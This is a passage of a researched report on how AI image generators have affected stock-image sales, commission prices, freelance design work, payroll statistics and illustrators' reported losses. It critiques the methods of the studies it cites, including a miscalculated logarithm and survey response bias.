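DJS Research's *Getty/Shutterstock Merger* (2026) surveyed 496 British customers of the two companies in December 2025 and January 2026 for the inquiry into the merger. Between 40% and 67% of them, depending on which service they used, had generated images or videos with AI in the past year. But most said they would have gone to another paid supplier if theirs had been unavailable for their latest purchase, and very few said they would have generated the picture instead.

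That answer offers only limited reassurance. The survey covered people who had bought or downloaded stock images within the past six to twelve months, so it missed anyone who had already given them up. It also asked about an occasion when the customer had chosen stock over AI. A designer who generates nine out of ten pictures with AI and buys the tenth because it has to show a real street in Leeds would truthfully answer that AI was no alternative. The response rate was also only 5% to 6.5%.

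### The leaked anime model and the price of a commission

Goldberg and Lam studied a site that fixed the prices of stock images, so those prices couldn't fall as they could on Mihuashi, a large Chinese site where customers commission drawings. *The Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Market Equilibrium* (Zhang, Yuan and Xiong, 2023) uses data on 197,068 orders placed on Mihuashi between January 2022 and February 2023.

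On 6 October 2022, three days after NovelAI launched its anime image generator, hackers leaked the model. Few people in China had been able to use foreign image generators, but the leak let anyone with a suitable computer make anime pictures for free. Zhang and colleagues compared orders for *tachie*, full-body drawings of anime characters, with orders for wallpapers, which they thought the model couldn't make well.

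They report that the average price of a *tachie* fell by 64%, the number of orders rose by 121%, and revenue rose by 56%. These numbers can't all be right. Revenue is the average price multiplied by the number of orders, so the first two figures imply that revenue fell by about 20% (0.36 × 2.21 ≈ 0.80).

The mistake is again in the logarithms, and this time the paper never corrects it. Zhang and colleagues read their estimates of −0.643 for price, 1.21 for orders and 0.567 for revenue directly as percentages. On a logarithmic scale, the changes in price and orders add up to the change in revenue, as they should (−0.643 + 1.21 = 0.567). Converting each estimate properly gives the following figures. The last column covers only orders that an artist completed.

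| | As reported | All orders, converted | Completed orders, converted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average price | −64% | −47% | −39% |
| Number of orders | +121% | +235% | +223% |
| Revenue | +56% | +76% | +97% |

The numbers now agree, since 0.526 × 3.353 is about 1.76. Prices fell less than the paper says, and orders and revenue grew more.

However, Zhang and colleagues measured prices by the lower end of the budget range each customer posted, such as 50 yuan for a range of 50 to 200, not by what the customer paid. For orders in general, the upper end was on average more than twice as high. If customers began to post wider ranges, the measured price would fall even if artists charged the same.

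More seriously, the study compares only two kinds of picture. Anything else that happened to *tachie* but not to wallpapers after October, such as a popular new game or a promotion on the site, would count as an effect of AI. The paper describes its results as highly significant, but its margins of error are practically zero, around 0.000000000000002. Such tiny margins are an artefact of using one affected category and one comparison category, which leaves almost no basis for estimating chance variation.

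About three quarters of the extra orders and two thirds of the extra revenue came from personal orders, for pictures that customers may not use commercially. The estimate implies that personal orders increased 19-fold and their prices fell by 63%. Commercial orders rose by 48%, and their prices fell by 9%. Zhang and colleagues suggest that cheaper production brought in customers who couldn't afford a drawing before. That may be part of the reason, but such a large increase within five months looks odd on a site where customers hire people, because they could now get anime pictures for free. A change in how the site promoted or classified personal orders would be a simpler explanation.

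Artists who had registered before the leak received 97% of completed orders after it, so newcomers with generators did not take over the market. Zhang and colleagues therefore advise artists to embrace AI, but they didn't observe who used AI or how long a drawing took. Revenue per order roughly halved. An artist who used AI to finish a drawing in a quarter of the time would have earned more per hour, while one who still drew everything by hand would have done more than three times the work for less than twice the money. The 97% figure also covers established artists as a group, so some of them could have had large losses.

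It is also puzzling that the same model set off the decline on Pixiv, where Kim and colleagues found illustrators posting less. Both results can be true, because an artist busy with cheap commissions has less time to post free pictures.

### Designers and illustrators on freelance sites

General freelance sites better represent commissions from businesses. *The Short-Term Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Employment* (Hui, Reshef and Zhou, 2024) followed about 81,000 freelancers on Upwork, one of the largest of these sites, from January 2022 to April 2023. After DALL-E 2 and Midjourney appeared, people who offered design, image editing and art got 2.1% fewer jobs a month than freelancers in less affected occupations, and earned 5.2% less. The average freelancer in the study made around $200 a month on the site, so a typical loss would be about $10 a month.

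*Who Is AI Replacing?*, by Demirci, Hannane and Zhu, reports a much larger effect. They analysed about 1.4 million job posts on a leading freelance site from July 2021 to July 2023, according to The Decoder. After image generators arrived, posts for graphic design and 3D modelling fell by 17% relative to posts for jobs that need manual skills.

The two estimates differ partly because one measures how much work clients offer and the other measures how much each remaining freelancer gets. Hui and colleagues collected profiles that were active in April 2023, so they missed anyone who had closed their account by then. If clients offered 17% less work and 15% of designers left, each remaining designer would have 0.83 / 0.85 = 98% as much work, a loss of only 2%. A small loss per remaining freelancer is therefore compatible with a large fall in demand, though I have no figure for how many designers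 left, and the studies also used different comparison groups.

*"Generate" the Future of Work through AI* (2023) found no clear effect on image work. Its researchers grouped jobs by the skills clients asked for, and suggested that the generators of the time weren't powerful or general enough to affect a wide range of jobs. That explanation was reasonable in 2023, when a designer still had to fix the lettering on almost any AI poster, but it is much less reasonable now.

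A good reputation may not protect artists from losing work. Hui and colleagues, who also studied writers after ChatGPT's release, found no evidence that freelancers with better records or higher rates lost less, and some signs that the best lost more. Brookings' *Is generative AI a job killer?* repeats the warning about experienced freelancers. One possible reason is that AI helps weaker freelancers catch up, so clients see less point in paying for the best.

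Later overviews of research on freelancing, such as *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) and *AI-Driven Transformation of Digital Platform Work* (2026), still rely on these early studies for image work. *Using the Tool That Replaces You* (2026) draws on newer interviews with 30 freelancers in Bangladesh, 11 of them in design and media. Ten of the 11 used generative AI, and seven, at least six of them users, said it was replacing human work. Mostafizur Rahman, a graphic designer, said that a logo used to take three to five days and that AI can now make one in 15 minutes at most. A sample of 11 is too small to show how much work has disappeared.

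### Who gained and who lost

Buyers benefited most. On the stock site they had more pictures to choose from at the same price, and on Mihuashi they could commission a drawing for about half the previous price. Customers who wanted pictures made without AI may be an exception. They could filter out AI images on the stock site, but fewer people were supplying images made without AI.

Platforms gained if they kept their customers. Mihuashi charges 5% of each order, so its income rises with revenue. The stock site's gain is harder to judge because it sells subscriptions. If existing subscribers use more of their monthly allowance, the site owes contributors more without receiving more. It also has to inspect a huge number of uploads. Goldberg and Lam quote a contributor on a forum who estimated a million a week, 85% to 90% of them AI images. The CMA found that Adobe's AI tools had been adopted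 far more widely than those of Getty and Shutterstock, so AI has helped some large platforms at the expense of others. Getty has since dropped its merger with Shutterstock, according to the CMA's *Getty abandons Shutterstock merger plans*.

New sellers could easily enter the market with AI images, but they did not necessarily earn a living. The 2025 estimates in numbers of images imply that an average open market gained about 59 AI images a month, of which about 7 (12%) sold. Before AI, 24% of new pictures in those markets sold. At $1 a sale, someone who uploaded 1,000 AI images would make about $120 if each successful picture sold once. Sellers need very large numbers of pictures to earn much, which helps to explain why the libraries filled up so fast.

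Results varied most among established artists. Stock contributors who didn't use AI lost more than a quarter of their sales as a group, and demand for freelance design fell. On Mihuashi, established artists earned more overall but had to complete far more orders to do so. None of these studies tracks individual artists everywhere they work, so they can't show whether a designer who lost jobs on Upwork found work elsewhere or lost work there too.

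### Why lawyers care about substitution

In the United States, companies that train AI models on copyrighted pictures without permission often argue that this is fair use, an exception in copyright law. Courts weigh four factors, including how the new use affects the original work's market or value. AI developers have argued that generated pictures don't substitute for human-made ones. Goldberg and Lam's results are evidence against this last claim, at least for stock images.

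The evidence doesn't settle a legal case, though. A court has to consider the works that a company copied, while Goldberg and Lam compared all AI images with all other images, without knowing which pictures had trained which model. A photographer whose work no company used would still lose sales to AI images, and a model trained only on licensed pictures could damage the market as much as one trained on copied ones. Much therefore depends on whether the law counts competition from AI images in general or only from images that replace a particular work.

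On the whole, the AI images in the study were somewhat unlike the pictures already on sale. That may help the developers, because courts also consider how much of the original somebody used. But the study measured the difference as a distance between embeddings, which Goldberg and Lam acknowledge isn't a legal test of copying.

### From stock images to commissioned art

The stock-image results are, in one respect, strong evidence for other markets. Customers bought the AI images even though they were labeled and priced the same as the others, so neither a lower price nor deception can explain the sales. In the label experiments, people liked a picture less when they thought AI had made it, but that dislike evidently didn't stop many customers from buying. AI images should appeal to buyers more where they are also far cheaper, as they are when the alternative is commissioning an artist.

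A commission, however, gives the customer things that a stock picture doesn't. A children's author who needs the same badger in a yellow raincoat on all 32 pages of a book won't find it in a stock library, and until recently wouldn't have got it from a generator either. The author may also want to discuss sketches or have a particular illustrator's name on the cover. Stock customers mostly want a wide range and a clear licence. So a 28% loss of stock sales doesn't mean that illustrators lost 28% of their commissions, and the smaller losses on Upwork up to 2023 are a reason to doubt that they did.

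The fixed price also makes the comparison harder. A stock contributor can't respond to AI by charging less, so the whole effect appears as lost sales and departing sellers. An illustrator, by contrast, can cut the price of a book cover from $800 to $500 and keep every client. Counts of jobs, uploads or active artists would then show no change, even though the illustrator's income had fallen by more than a third.

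## What employment and pay statistics show

Official pay statistics could in principle show the lost income of illustrators who keep all their clients by charging less. But the most detailed figures cover only people on a payroll, and many illustrators work for themselves.

### Who is on the payroll

According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' occupational profile *Craft and Fine Artists*, 57% of American craft and fine artists were self-employed in 2024. Illustrators have no official category of their own; the profile includes them among the fine artists, with painters and sculptors.

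The US government counts each occupation in two ways. A survey of employers covers payroll jobs, and a broader estimate adds the self-employed. Adobe's *The economic state of creative professions* (2026) compiles both counts, along with payroll workers' median pay:

| | Payroll jobs, May 2025 | All jobs, 2024 | Change in median pay after inflation, 2015–2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graphic designers | 197,830 | 265,900 | −1.2% |
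| Art directors | 53,070 | 135,000 | −5.8% |
| Special effects artists and animators | 19,970 | 57,100 | +17.4% |
| Fine artists, including illustrators | 11,220 | 26,500 | −12.1% |

The employer survey covers most graphic designers but fewer than half of the people in the other three groups. The pay changes are also weak evidence about AI's effects, because the public had image generators for only the last three of the ten years. Animators' pay rose sharply up to 2022, and fine artists' pay peaked around 2021, before the tools became available.

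The clearest warning sign is in graphic design. The Bureau of Labor Statistics counted 212,720 graphic designers on payrolls in May 2023 and 214,260 in May 2024. By May 2025 the number had fallen 7.7%, to 197,830. The 2023 count had a margin of error of about 1.4% either way, so the drop is unlikely to be due to chance. Each year's figure draws on three years of survey responses, so a sudden change can show up late.

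Official forecasters had expected graphic design to gain 5,600 jobs between 2024 and 2034. Payroll jobs alone fell by 16,430 in the first year.

Graphic designers' median pay rose by 2.7% over the same year, roughly in line with prices. But the median can rise without anyone getting a raise if the lowest-paid designers lose their jobs. Suppose a studio has five designers, who earn $40,000, $50,000, $60,000, $70,000 and $80,000. The median is $60,000. If the studio dismisses the two lowest-paid designers, the median rises to $70,000. If AI mainly replaces junior designers, median pay could still rise while entry-level jobs disappear.

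The figures for illustrators are too imprecise to show much. Employers had 10,910 fine artists in May 2023, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Occupational Employment and Wages, May 2023*. The figure for May 2025 was slightly higher, at 11,220, but the 2023 figure could have been anywhere from about 9,100 to 12,700, so a loss of one job in ten could easily go unnoticed. Fine artists' median pay fell 8.4% in the year to May 2025, from $60,560 to $55,490. Adobe rightly warns against reading much into a single year for such a small group.

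### Makridis's comparison of artistic occupations

Jobs or pay can fall for many reasons besides AI. To isolate AI's effect, Christos Makridis, a researcher at Arizona State University and the polling company Gallup, compared artistic occupations that are more exposed to language models with those that are less exposed. The study, *The Labor Market Effect of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Artists*, appeared in the *Journal of Cultural Economics* in 2026.

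The data run from 2017 to 2024 and come from the employer survey and the American Community Survey, a large household survey that includes the self-employed. Makridis used an event study of the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. An event study is a form of difference-in-differences that estimates the gap between the groups separately for each year.

The exposure score comes from an index published in 2024. It estimates the share of an occupation's tasks that a language model could perform or help with. In *AI Is Changing Creative Work, but the Arts Aren't Disappearing*, an article for Gallup, Makridis gives some of the scores:

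| Occupation | Exposure |
|---|---|
| Music directors and composers | 0.70 |
| Special effects artists and animators | 0.54 |
| Art directors, producers and directors, disc jockeys | about 0.50 |
| Craft artists, choreographers | 0.27 to 0.28 |
| Actors | 0.18 |
| Dancers | 0.04 |

In the employer survey, earnings did slightly better in the more exposed occupations than in the others, but the difference could be due to chance. Employment in some highly exposed occupations grew more slowly in 2023, though this result depended on the statistical model. In the household survey, artists in more exposed occupations earned modestly more in 2023 but lost part of that gain in 2024. Their working hours rose more clearly, starting in 2022.

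Makridis concludes that there is little evidence so far of a broad fall in artists' earnings. This describes the estimates fairly, but they are imprecise. In *Post-ChatGPT*, an interview with the W. P. Carey School of Business at Makridis's own university, Makridis says the standard errors were high and calls the findings "consistent with a cautiously optimistic interpretation". Because the margins of error are large, failing to detect a loss is weak evidence that there was none.

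The rise in hours is harder to interpret than the earnings figures. ChatGPT came out only a month before the end of 2022, so something else probably started the increase. Longer hours also aren't necessarily good for artists. If their earnings rise by 2% and their hours by 5%, they make about 3% less per hour.

In the same interview, Makridis says that people who adopt generative AI seem to earn slightly more. The event study can't show this because it measures exposure, not adoption, so composers count as highly exposed even if they never use ChatGPT.

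Makridis measured actual use of AI with a Gallup panel that surveyed workers repeatedly between 2023 and 2025. About one in four artists used AI frequently, compared with one in five workers overall, and artists were more likely than others to use it to generate ideas. When artists started using AI more, their job satisfaction and burnout changed little on average. The panel is better evidence of how employed artists use AI than of whether clients still need them.

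### An index made for language models

A more basic limitation is that the study's index ranks occupations by what language models can do, not what image generators can do, which is why composers rank highest. Its "artists" also include musicians, actors and dancers, and neither the paper's abstract nor the Gallup article gives a separate estimate for visual artists.

Such a comparison could even make a loss among illustrators look like a gain for other artists. If illustrators scored 0.3 on the index, they would count as less exposed. If image generators then cut their earnings by 10% and nothing changed for anyone else, average earnings in the less exposed occupations would fall, and composers and animators would appear to have gained from AI.

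Other events also affected the occupations differently. Hollywood actors, who count as less exposed, were on strike for nearly four months of 2023, which would have made the more exposed occupations look better by comparison. The recovery of live performance after the pandemic would have made them look worse. The data end in 2024, before the release of the ChatGPT image generator used to make the Ghibli pictures.

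A Canadian study, *The Art in Artificial Intelligence* (Vu and Laghaei, 2026), uses a more detailed measure. It scores occupations for exposure to AI and for complementarity, meaning how far AI would assist workers instead of replacing parts of their work. The study applies these scores to roughly 690,000 people who worked in Canada's creative industries in 2021. This group is also very broad and includes journalists, programmers and web developers.

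Vu and Laghaei find that about 42% of creative workers in Canada are in jobs with high complementarity, compared with 41% of the whole workforce. This difference barely supports their claim that AI will often assist creative workers because their occupations have relatively high complementarity. Among workers with high exposure to AI, the creative sector does worse, with 59% in jobs with low complementarity, compared with 52% across the workforce.

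Vu and Laghaei are more convincing on how artists might lose work. They expect the damage to come mainly from people outside the creative professions who use AI to make their own pictures. They also found that creative uses of AI are concentrated in tasks where mistakes do little harm, such as generating graphics. A slightly odd picture on a restaurant menu matters far less than a slightly wrong dose of medicine. Exposure scores miss this risk because they measure what AI could do within an artist's job, and don't count customers who make their own pictures instead of hiring an artist.

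### Two hundred thousand fewer creative jobs

Totals for whole industries look much worse than Makridis's estimates. *AI and the Fall? of the Creative Class* (Politano, September 2026) reported that American creative industries had lost more than 200,000 jobs in four years, including about 50,000 in the last year. Similar losses had occurred only in the recessions of 2001 and 2008.

Two days later, the news site Futurism ran the story under the headline *Creative Industries Have Been Eviscerated by AI, Data Shows* (Wilkins, 2026). Joseph Politano, a data journalist, had been more careful in the original article. He put a question mark in its title and wrote that the exact number of jobs lost to AI is extremely difficult to prove, partly because media companies are reluctant to discuss their use of it.

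The shrinking industries are film and sound recording, publishing, broadcasting, streaming and graphic design. Nearly half of the lost jobs were in film and sound recording, and more than 70,000 were in publishing. Together these made up roughly four fifths of the losses, leaving perhaps 40,000 in the other industries, including graphic design.

These figures also count jobs by industry, not by occupation. The total includes a film company's accountants and drivers but excludes a supermarket's designers and self-employed illustrators. The 200,000 is therefore not an estimate of how many artists lost their jobs.

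The size of the job loss in film depends heavily on the starting date. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, jobs in film and video production peaked at 289,000 in October 2022, just before ChatGPT came out. By February 2026 they had fallen by about 104,000, or 36%, to 185,200. But the industry had only about 234,000 jobs ten years earlier, and employment was flat for several years before the pandemic. So more than half of the fall since 2022 only reversed an unusual boom, which leaves a loss of about 49,000 jobs still unexplained.

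Several factors may have contributed to the job losses. Axios (2026) points to the end of the streaming boom, mergers and production moving abroad. Politano adds competition from people who make videos for social media. Newspapers and magazines had already been cutting jobs for decades.

Otis College's *Creative Disruption* (2026) reports a similar pattern in California, where creative employment fell from 848,000 in late 2022 to about 734,000. Film, television and sound lost 29.6% of their jobs, and traditional media lost 33.8%. The report's opening heading states that AI is not the reason. The losses were concentrated in industries with other serious problems, which supports that view but doesn't rule out a smaller effect of AI on, say, graphic designers.

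Politano's best evidence that AI contributed to job losses is that every digital creative industry lost jobs while in-person entertainment grew. This resembles a difference-in-differences comparison, with live entertainment as the group less exposed to AI. But the pandemic had earlier pushed the two in opposite directions, because theatres and museums closed while people at home watched more television. Some of the later contrast would therefore have appeared without AI, as audiences went out again.

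Graphic design is a small part of the 200,000, but it is the part most relevant to image generators. Politano describes its decline as unusual after years of stability, and the number of graphic designers across all industries also fell. Neither figure shows why. Employers may have replaced designers with image generators, given other staff template software such as Canva, or hired web designers instead.

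### Adobe's job postings

Adobe's *How AI Is Redistributing Creative Work* (2026) reached a more optimistic conclusion, finding "redistribution rather than replacement". Adobe sells image generators and design software to the people it studied, so it has a commercial interest in that conclusion. The evidence also has a serious flaw.

Adobe reports that US job postings for creative professionals rose by 8% between September 2025 and April 2026, from about 10,500 to 11,300. It took the September postings from the job site Indeed and two portfolio sites, Behance and Dribbble, but got the April postings from a data company, Revelio Labs, after Indeed changed its policy. The change of source could easily explain an 8% difference, and employers may also hire more in spring than in autumn.

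The same problem affects Adobe's finding that larger companies' share of creative postings rose from 64% to 69%. Small clients may be more common on portfolio sites than in Revelio's data.

Even at face value, the figures aren't very reassuring for artists who avoid AI. The share of postings that asked for AI skills rose from 10% to 15%. There were about 650 more postings that asked for these skills and only about 150 more that didn't.

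In the same month, June 2026, Adobe published its compilation of official figures, which includes the 7.7% fall in graphic designers. Both reports could be right, since the fall came before September 2025 and hiring could have recovered later. But the official count deserves more weight than a comparison between two unrelated samples of adverts, because it uses the same survey each year.

Some of the evidence from Adobe's interviews and surveys also fits replacement better than redistribution. Several respondents said they were making fewer social media graphics because clients now generated their own. Demand held up for adverts and other important work, where clients often banned AI from the final version. Among the 403 American professionals in Adobe's main survey, about 86% felt positive about AI overall, yet 46% were likely to call it a threat to their profession. Illustrators may enjoy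 using AI for brainstorming but still worry that clients will use it instead of hiring them.

Adobe also estimates that 12 million Americans are training for creative work, about three times the number of current creative professionals and students combined. It based this on the share of people in an online survey who said they intended to switch careers, so the real number may be far lower. Official forecasts project only about 65,000 openings a year across the nine creative occupations in Adobe's compilation, most of them to replace people who leave. If AI leads even a small fraction of those 12 million to compete for design work, artists' pay could fall without a drop in demand.

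### Lost commissions are not always lost jobs

National figures are most likely to miss losses among freelancers. An illustrator whose commissions fall from 20 a year to 12 still counts as employed. The household survey also collects earnings data, so it can detect such a loss if enough illustrators respond, but it groups illustrators with other artists.

The survey also classifies people by their main job, and many artists have a second one. Suppose three illustrators earn $50,000, $40,000 and $30,000 from their art, an average of $40,000. AI then cuts each income by 20%, to $40,000, $32,000 and $24,000. The lowest earner starts teaching more hours, and the survey counts that person as a teacher. The average for the remaining two is $36,000, so the statistics show a 10% fall even though all three lost 20% of their income from art.

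Payroll figures can also overstate lost work, because somebody who loses a staff job may continue as a freelancer. In New York City, employment in creative industries has fallen by about 6% since 2019, while the number of self-employed creative workers has risen by 12%, according to *NYC’s creative workers are increasingly self-employed, report says* (Frishberg, 2026). Artists who lost staff jobs may still be working, but without health insurance or paid leave from an employer. The shift began before image generators existed, so AI can't be its only cause.

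National figures are still a useful check on evidence from the hardest-hit groups. Hui and colleagues found that designers and artists on Upwork had already lost some work by April 2023, and clients on another freelance site posted fewer design jobs. Yet the number of graphic designers on American payrolls rose slightly in the year to May 2024, so the early losses on freelance sites did not extend to all designers that year. Clients can easily stop ordering small one-off jobs, but a staff designer also attends meetings, knows the brand and fixes other people's files.

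The totals also limit how much damage AI could have done to staff designers overall. If it had eliminated a third of graphic designers' payroll jobs by May 2025, other employers would have had to create almost as many new ones to keep the total fall since 2023 at 7%, which is hard to believe. The totals set no such limit for self-employed illustrators, because the employer survey doesn't count them.

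The US Bureau of Economic Analysis stopped its arts and culture statistics in February 2026, according to *Why Did the US Stop Tracking Its Trillion-Dollar Creative Economy?* (Córdova, 2026). The statistics covered more than 4% of the American economy, and they won't be available to judge the effects of tools released since then.

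## What artists report about lost work

Official statistics cover self-employed illustrators badly, so trade associations and researchers have asked artists directly. An art director may tell an illustrator that the publisher chose ChatGPT over her, but no payroll survey or sales record would show that. Answering these surveys is voluntary, however, so the results depend heavily on who responds.

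### British illustrators' losses

In autumn 2026 the Association of Illustrators, a British trade body, published a survey of 549 illustrators. According to the Beijing newspaper 新京报's *AI冲击插画行业，英国近半数受访者曾因此失去工作机会* (2026), 46% had lost work because a client chose to use generative AI, up from 32% in 2025.

More than half of the respondents said their income from illustration had fallen over the previous 12 months. This is less alarming than it sounds, because freelance incomes go up and down. If every illustrator were equally likely to have a better or a worse year, about half would report a fall in any year, even without AI. It is harder to dismiss the finding that 22% of this group had lost more than half their income. Even so, the association warns against blaming AI for everything, because the economy is weak and clients have long been squeezing creative budgets.

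The association also asked how much money AI had cost people. Among those who knew they had lost work to AI and could estimate the amount, more than half put the past year's loss at £2,500 or more, 40% at £5,000 or more and nearly a quarter at £10,000 or more. The median loss was therefore between £2,500 and £5,000.

SmarterArticles' *Who Draws the Next Gruffalo* (2026) reports that the average loss in the 2025 survey was £9,262. A few large losses can pull an average far above the median, so losses haven't necessarily shrunk since then. If nine illustrators lose £3,000 each and one loses £65,000, the average is £9,200 but the median is £3,000.

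Artists can also be wrong about what they have lost. A client who cancels a job may explain why, but artists don't hear from clients who use AI instead of contacting them, so some losses to AI go unreported. In other cases, illustrators may blame AI for a job that the client dropped to save money.

### How a true rate of 30% can become 46%

Anyone with the link could take the 2026 survey. The invitation, the Association of Illustrators' *AI and the Future of Illustration*, mentions reduced fees, shorter deadlines and style imitation before the first question. It says the answers will support campaigning and talks with the government, and asks people to share the survey with other illustrators, agents, teachers and graduates. It also invites people whose work AI hasn't affected, but they have less reason to spend ten minutes on the survey than an illustrator who has just lost a book cover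 to an image generator.

Suppose there are 1,000 illustrators, of whom 300 have lost work to AI, and those who have lost work are twice as likely to respond:

| | Lost work | Did not lose work | Share who lost work |
|---|---|---|---|
| All illustrators | 300 | 700 | 30% |
| Response rate | 20% | 10% | |
| Respondents | 60 | 70 | 46% |

In general, if p is the true share and people who lost work are k times as likely to respond,

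reported share = k × p / (k × p + 1 − p)

With p = 0.3 and k = 2, this is 0.6 / 1.3, or 46%.

A bigger sample doesn't reduce this bias if the response rates stay the same. With 10,000 illustrators, 600 of the 1,300 respondents would have lost work, which is still 46%. A random sample of 549 people would have a margin of error of about 4 percentage points, but that covers only chance, not differences in who responds. Extra responses reduce the bias only if they come from people who would otherwise have ignored the survey, which limits the invitation's claim that "the more illustrators respond, the stronger the evidence becomes".

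Nobody knows the value of k, and it could be below 1 because illustrators who lost so much work that they changed careers may no longer hear about such surveys. The association could get a better idea by picking members at random and following up until nearly all of them had answered.

Surveys of this kind often have low response rates. The Society of Authors invited 12,500 members, as well as other authors, to take part in its January 2024 survey of writers, illustrators and translators and got nearly 800 responses, according to downthetubes' *Society of Authors survey reveals a third of translators* (2024). The response rate was therefore about 6% at most.

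### Artists who refuse AI and artists who use it daily

Jiang, Taylor and Agnew (2026), in *How Professional Visual Artists are Negotiating Generative AI in the Workplace*, surveyed 378 artists between October 2025 and January 2026. More than half lived in the United States, and three quarters made their living mainly from art. The main results were:

| | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Never use generative AI in their work | 85% |
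| Feel that they compete with generative AI | 80% |
| Say it has reduced their opportunities to earn | 90% |
| Say it has reduced their income | 54% |
| Report disruption to their employment or business | 61% |

The 90% and the 54% may differ partly because an artist who loses one client can find another, and so have fewer opportunities without earning less. Some respondents may also have answered the question about opportunities based on their general feelings about AI. The income question is more concrete and so probably a better guide to displacement, though respondents still had to judge whether AI was the cause.

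Jiang and colleagues took care to survey real artists. They recruited 35 people through a professional convention and trusted contacts, and asked everyone else for evidence such as a portfolio. But their sample may not be typical of artists. The lead researcher, who is also a professional illustrator, asked artists in their social network to share the survey on sites such as Bluesky and Discord. Almost all respondents (99%) disliked generative AI, and 92% disliked it strongly. The researchers acknowledge that a survey about AI's effects on work may attract people with strong negative views, and don't claim that their sample represents all artists.

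Other samples gave very different results. In a survey of British creative professionals by DIGIT Lab, a research centre at the University of Exeter, 94% used AI somewhere in their process, according to Dezeen's *Designers most likely among creatives to believe AI dulls creativity*. The sample included writers and journalists, which explains some of the difference. But Jiang and colleagues also counted text tools such as ChatGPT, and 85% of their respondents avoided AI, so recruitment probably explains much of the gap. Adobe's *How creatives are thinking about AI* (2026) describes most of its nearly 2,000 respondents as neither enthusiasts nor opponents.

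The wording of questions matters too. DIGIT Lab asked people whether AI-generated work "often feels homogenised and less likely to connect with audiences". This is two questions in one, and both lead respondents towards a negative answer. DIGIT Lab's *Four in five designers 81 percent say AI dulls creativity* (2026) then describes the 78% who agreed as believing that AI is making creative work feel "soulless".

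Even artists who are happy to use AI don't usually report earning more from it. *Creatives use AI daily, but few are earning more from it* (May, 2026) describes a survey of 1,033 creatives by Envato, a company that sells design templates, stock images and AI tools. Although 58% used AI every day, only one in four reported any financial benefit. Envato has an interest in showing that AI raises earnings, so this modest result is fairly credible. It also fits the economics of cheaper production, since clients can get most of the benefit once every designer works faster.

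*Is AI creating a divide among creatives?* (Foley, 2026) reports that adoption is higher among creatives who can "afford to take the risk". If better-off artists are more likely to adopt AI, users will earn more than non-users even if the tools don't raise their income, so comparing the two groups' earnings wouldn't show whether AI pays.

A survey that isn't about AI may attract a more ordinary mix of people. In an annual survey of about 1,500 illustrators worldwide, median earnings were rising for full-time illustrators in the United States and Britain but falling for part-timers, according to The Daily Cartoonist's *State of Illustration 2025* (2025). More illustrators were also taking jobs outside the field, so the rise among full-timers may partly reflect which illustrators remained in that group, as with the official pay figures.

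### Who loses most, and where

The Association of Illustrators found that 60% of respondents who considered themselves marginalised had lost work to AI, compared with 36% of the others. Jiang and colleagues suggest a possible reason, which is that art often happens outside ordinary employment and so may be a more accessible career for disabled people and others who face discrimination. If these artists rely more on freelance work, they have less protection when clients switch to AI. But the British figures don't show whether the two groups did the same kinds of work.

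Because the two groups answered differently, the overall result also depends on the mix of respondents. The three percentages imply that roughly 42% of respondents considered themselves marginalised. If 20% had, with the same answers within each group, the overall result would have been 41% instead of 46%.

Results from Asia are harder to compare. *One in ten Japanese creatives loses income to generative AI* (2026) summarises a survey by the Freelance League of Japan in which about 12% of creatives, including manga artists and illustrators, said they had lost income because of generative AI. Some said clients had demanded lower fees, shorter deadlines or the use of AI tools.

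The Japanese figure is far below the 54% that Jiang and colleagues found. If the true rate among the artists Jiang's team approached were also 12%, uneven response alone could explain the gap only if those who had lost income were almost nine times as likely to respond as the others. More probably, the surveys differed in several ways, including the occupations covered and the artists' clients.

Azmi (2026) reports in *Hired to draw, told to prompt* that Malaysia's creative sector had 1,087 job losses for every 1,000 workers between 2022 and 2025, based on government data. The rate can exceed 1,000 because some people lost more than one job. This was the highest rate of any occupation studied, but the group also includes advertising, marketing and public relations workers. A rate this high suggests that many of the jobs were short-lived anyway, and the data don't show how many losses AI caused.

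### Hired to draw, then told to write prompts

Azmi's article describes the experience of Ain Moses, a 25-year-old Malaysian illustrator. After finishing a degree in graphic design in 2025, she joined a textbook publisher as an illustrator, but says she "ended up becoming a prompt editor". She typed instructions into an image generator until it produced the picture the publisher wanted. She later resigned, and a viral Instagram post about the experience brought her a commission for a children's book, according to SmarterArticles.

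While Ain was at the publisher, an employment survey would have counted her as an employed illustrator. *Creative work in the age of generative AI*, which uses American data, concludes that AI is shifting artists' tasks more than replacing artists. Ain's story shows that such a shift can remove the part of the job an artist trained for. *GenAI and Creative Labor* (2026), an article in the journal *Work and Occupations*, notes that creative work long seemed resistant to automation because it depends on human judgement, interpretation and expression. Ain's publisher still needed someone to judge which pictures to use, but it no longer needed her to draw them.

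Similar changes affect freelancers. In the British survey, 62% had received AI images from clients as part of a brief or moodboard, and clients had asked 36% to copy, alter or redraw an AI image. Corrêa de Brito (2026) writes in *Quase metade dos ilustradores britânicos, incluindo quadrinistas, já perdeu trabalho* that comics artists also reported losing work to AI and getting jobs redrawing its output. Sales records would count a redrawing job as an ordinary commission. The job might be extra work from a client who couldn't have afforded an original drawing, or it might replace a better-paid commission in which the artist would have chosen the composition. The survey doesn't separate these cases. Queen Mary University of London's *Creative industry workers feel job worth and security under threat from AI* describes the same kind of change among 335 British creative workers, whose employers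 and clients often asked them to review AI output instead of making original work.

Some artists also report pressure on fees and deadlines, though most don't. In the British survey, 31% had faced pressure to accept lower fees and 27% had faced demands for faster delivery. Jiang and colleagues found that 33% of their respondents had seen shorter deadlines, while 65% had seen no change. The two deadline figures are fairly close even though the surveys recruited people differently, which makes them more believable.

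In Jiang and colleagues' survey, about a third of artists said their bosses or clients encouraged AI use, about a third said they discouraged it, and the rest reported neither. Encouragement came mostly from employers. One respondent's former boss had said "employees who want a future in this company need to embrace AI", although departments that tried it had found it worse for some tasks. Discouragement came mostly from freelancers' clients, who worried about copyright, quality and their reputations. An illustrator said publishing clients strictly enforced a ban on AI, while advertising clients were more relaxed.

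Staff artists may be less likely than freelancers to lose their income at once, but they can find it harder to refuse AI tools. A freelancer can look for clients who don't want AI, as several respondents did.

### Customers who want a human hand

Some artists have gained from the spread of AI images. An illustrator and printmaker told Jiang and colleagues that it "just brought me more customers", because people cared more about handmade things than one might think. In Creative Boom's *AI and the future of commercial illustration*, the illustrator Nikki Scioscia describes a new business that wanted its clients to see that a human had made the pictures. Scioscia went back to sketching in pencil and inking on paper for the job.

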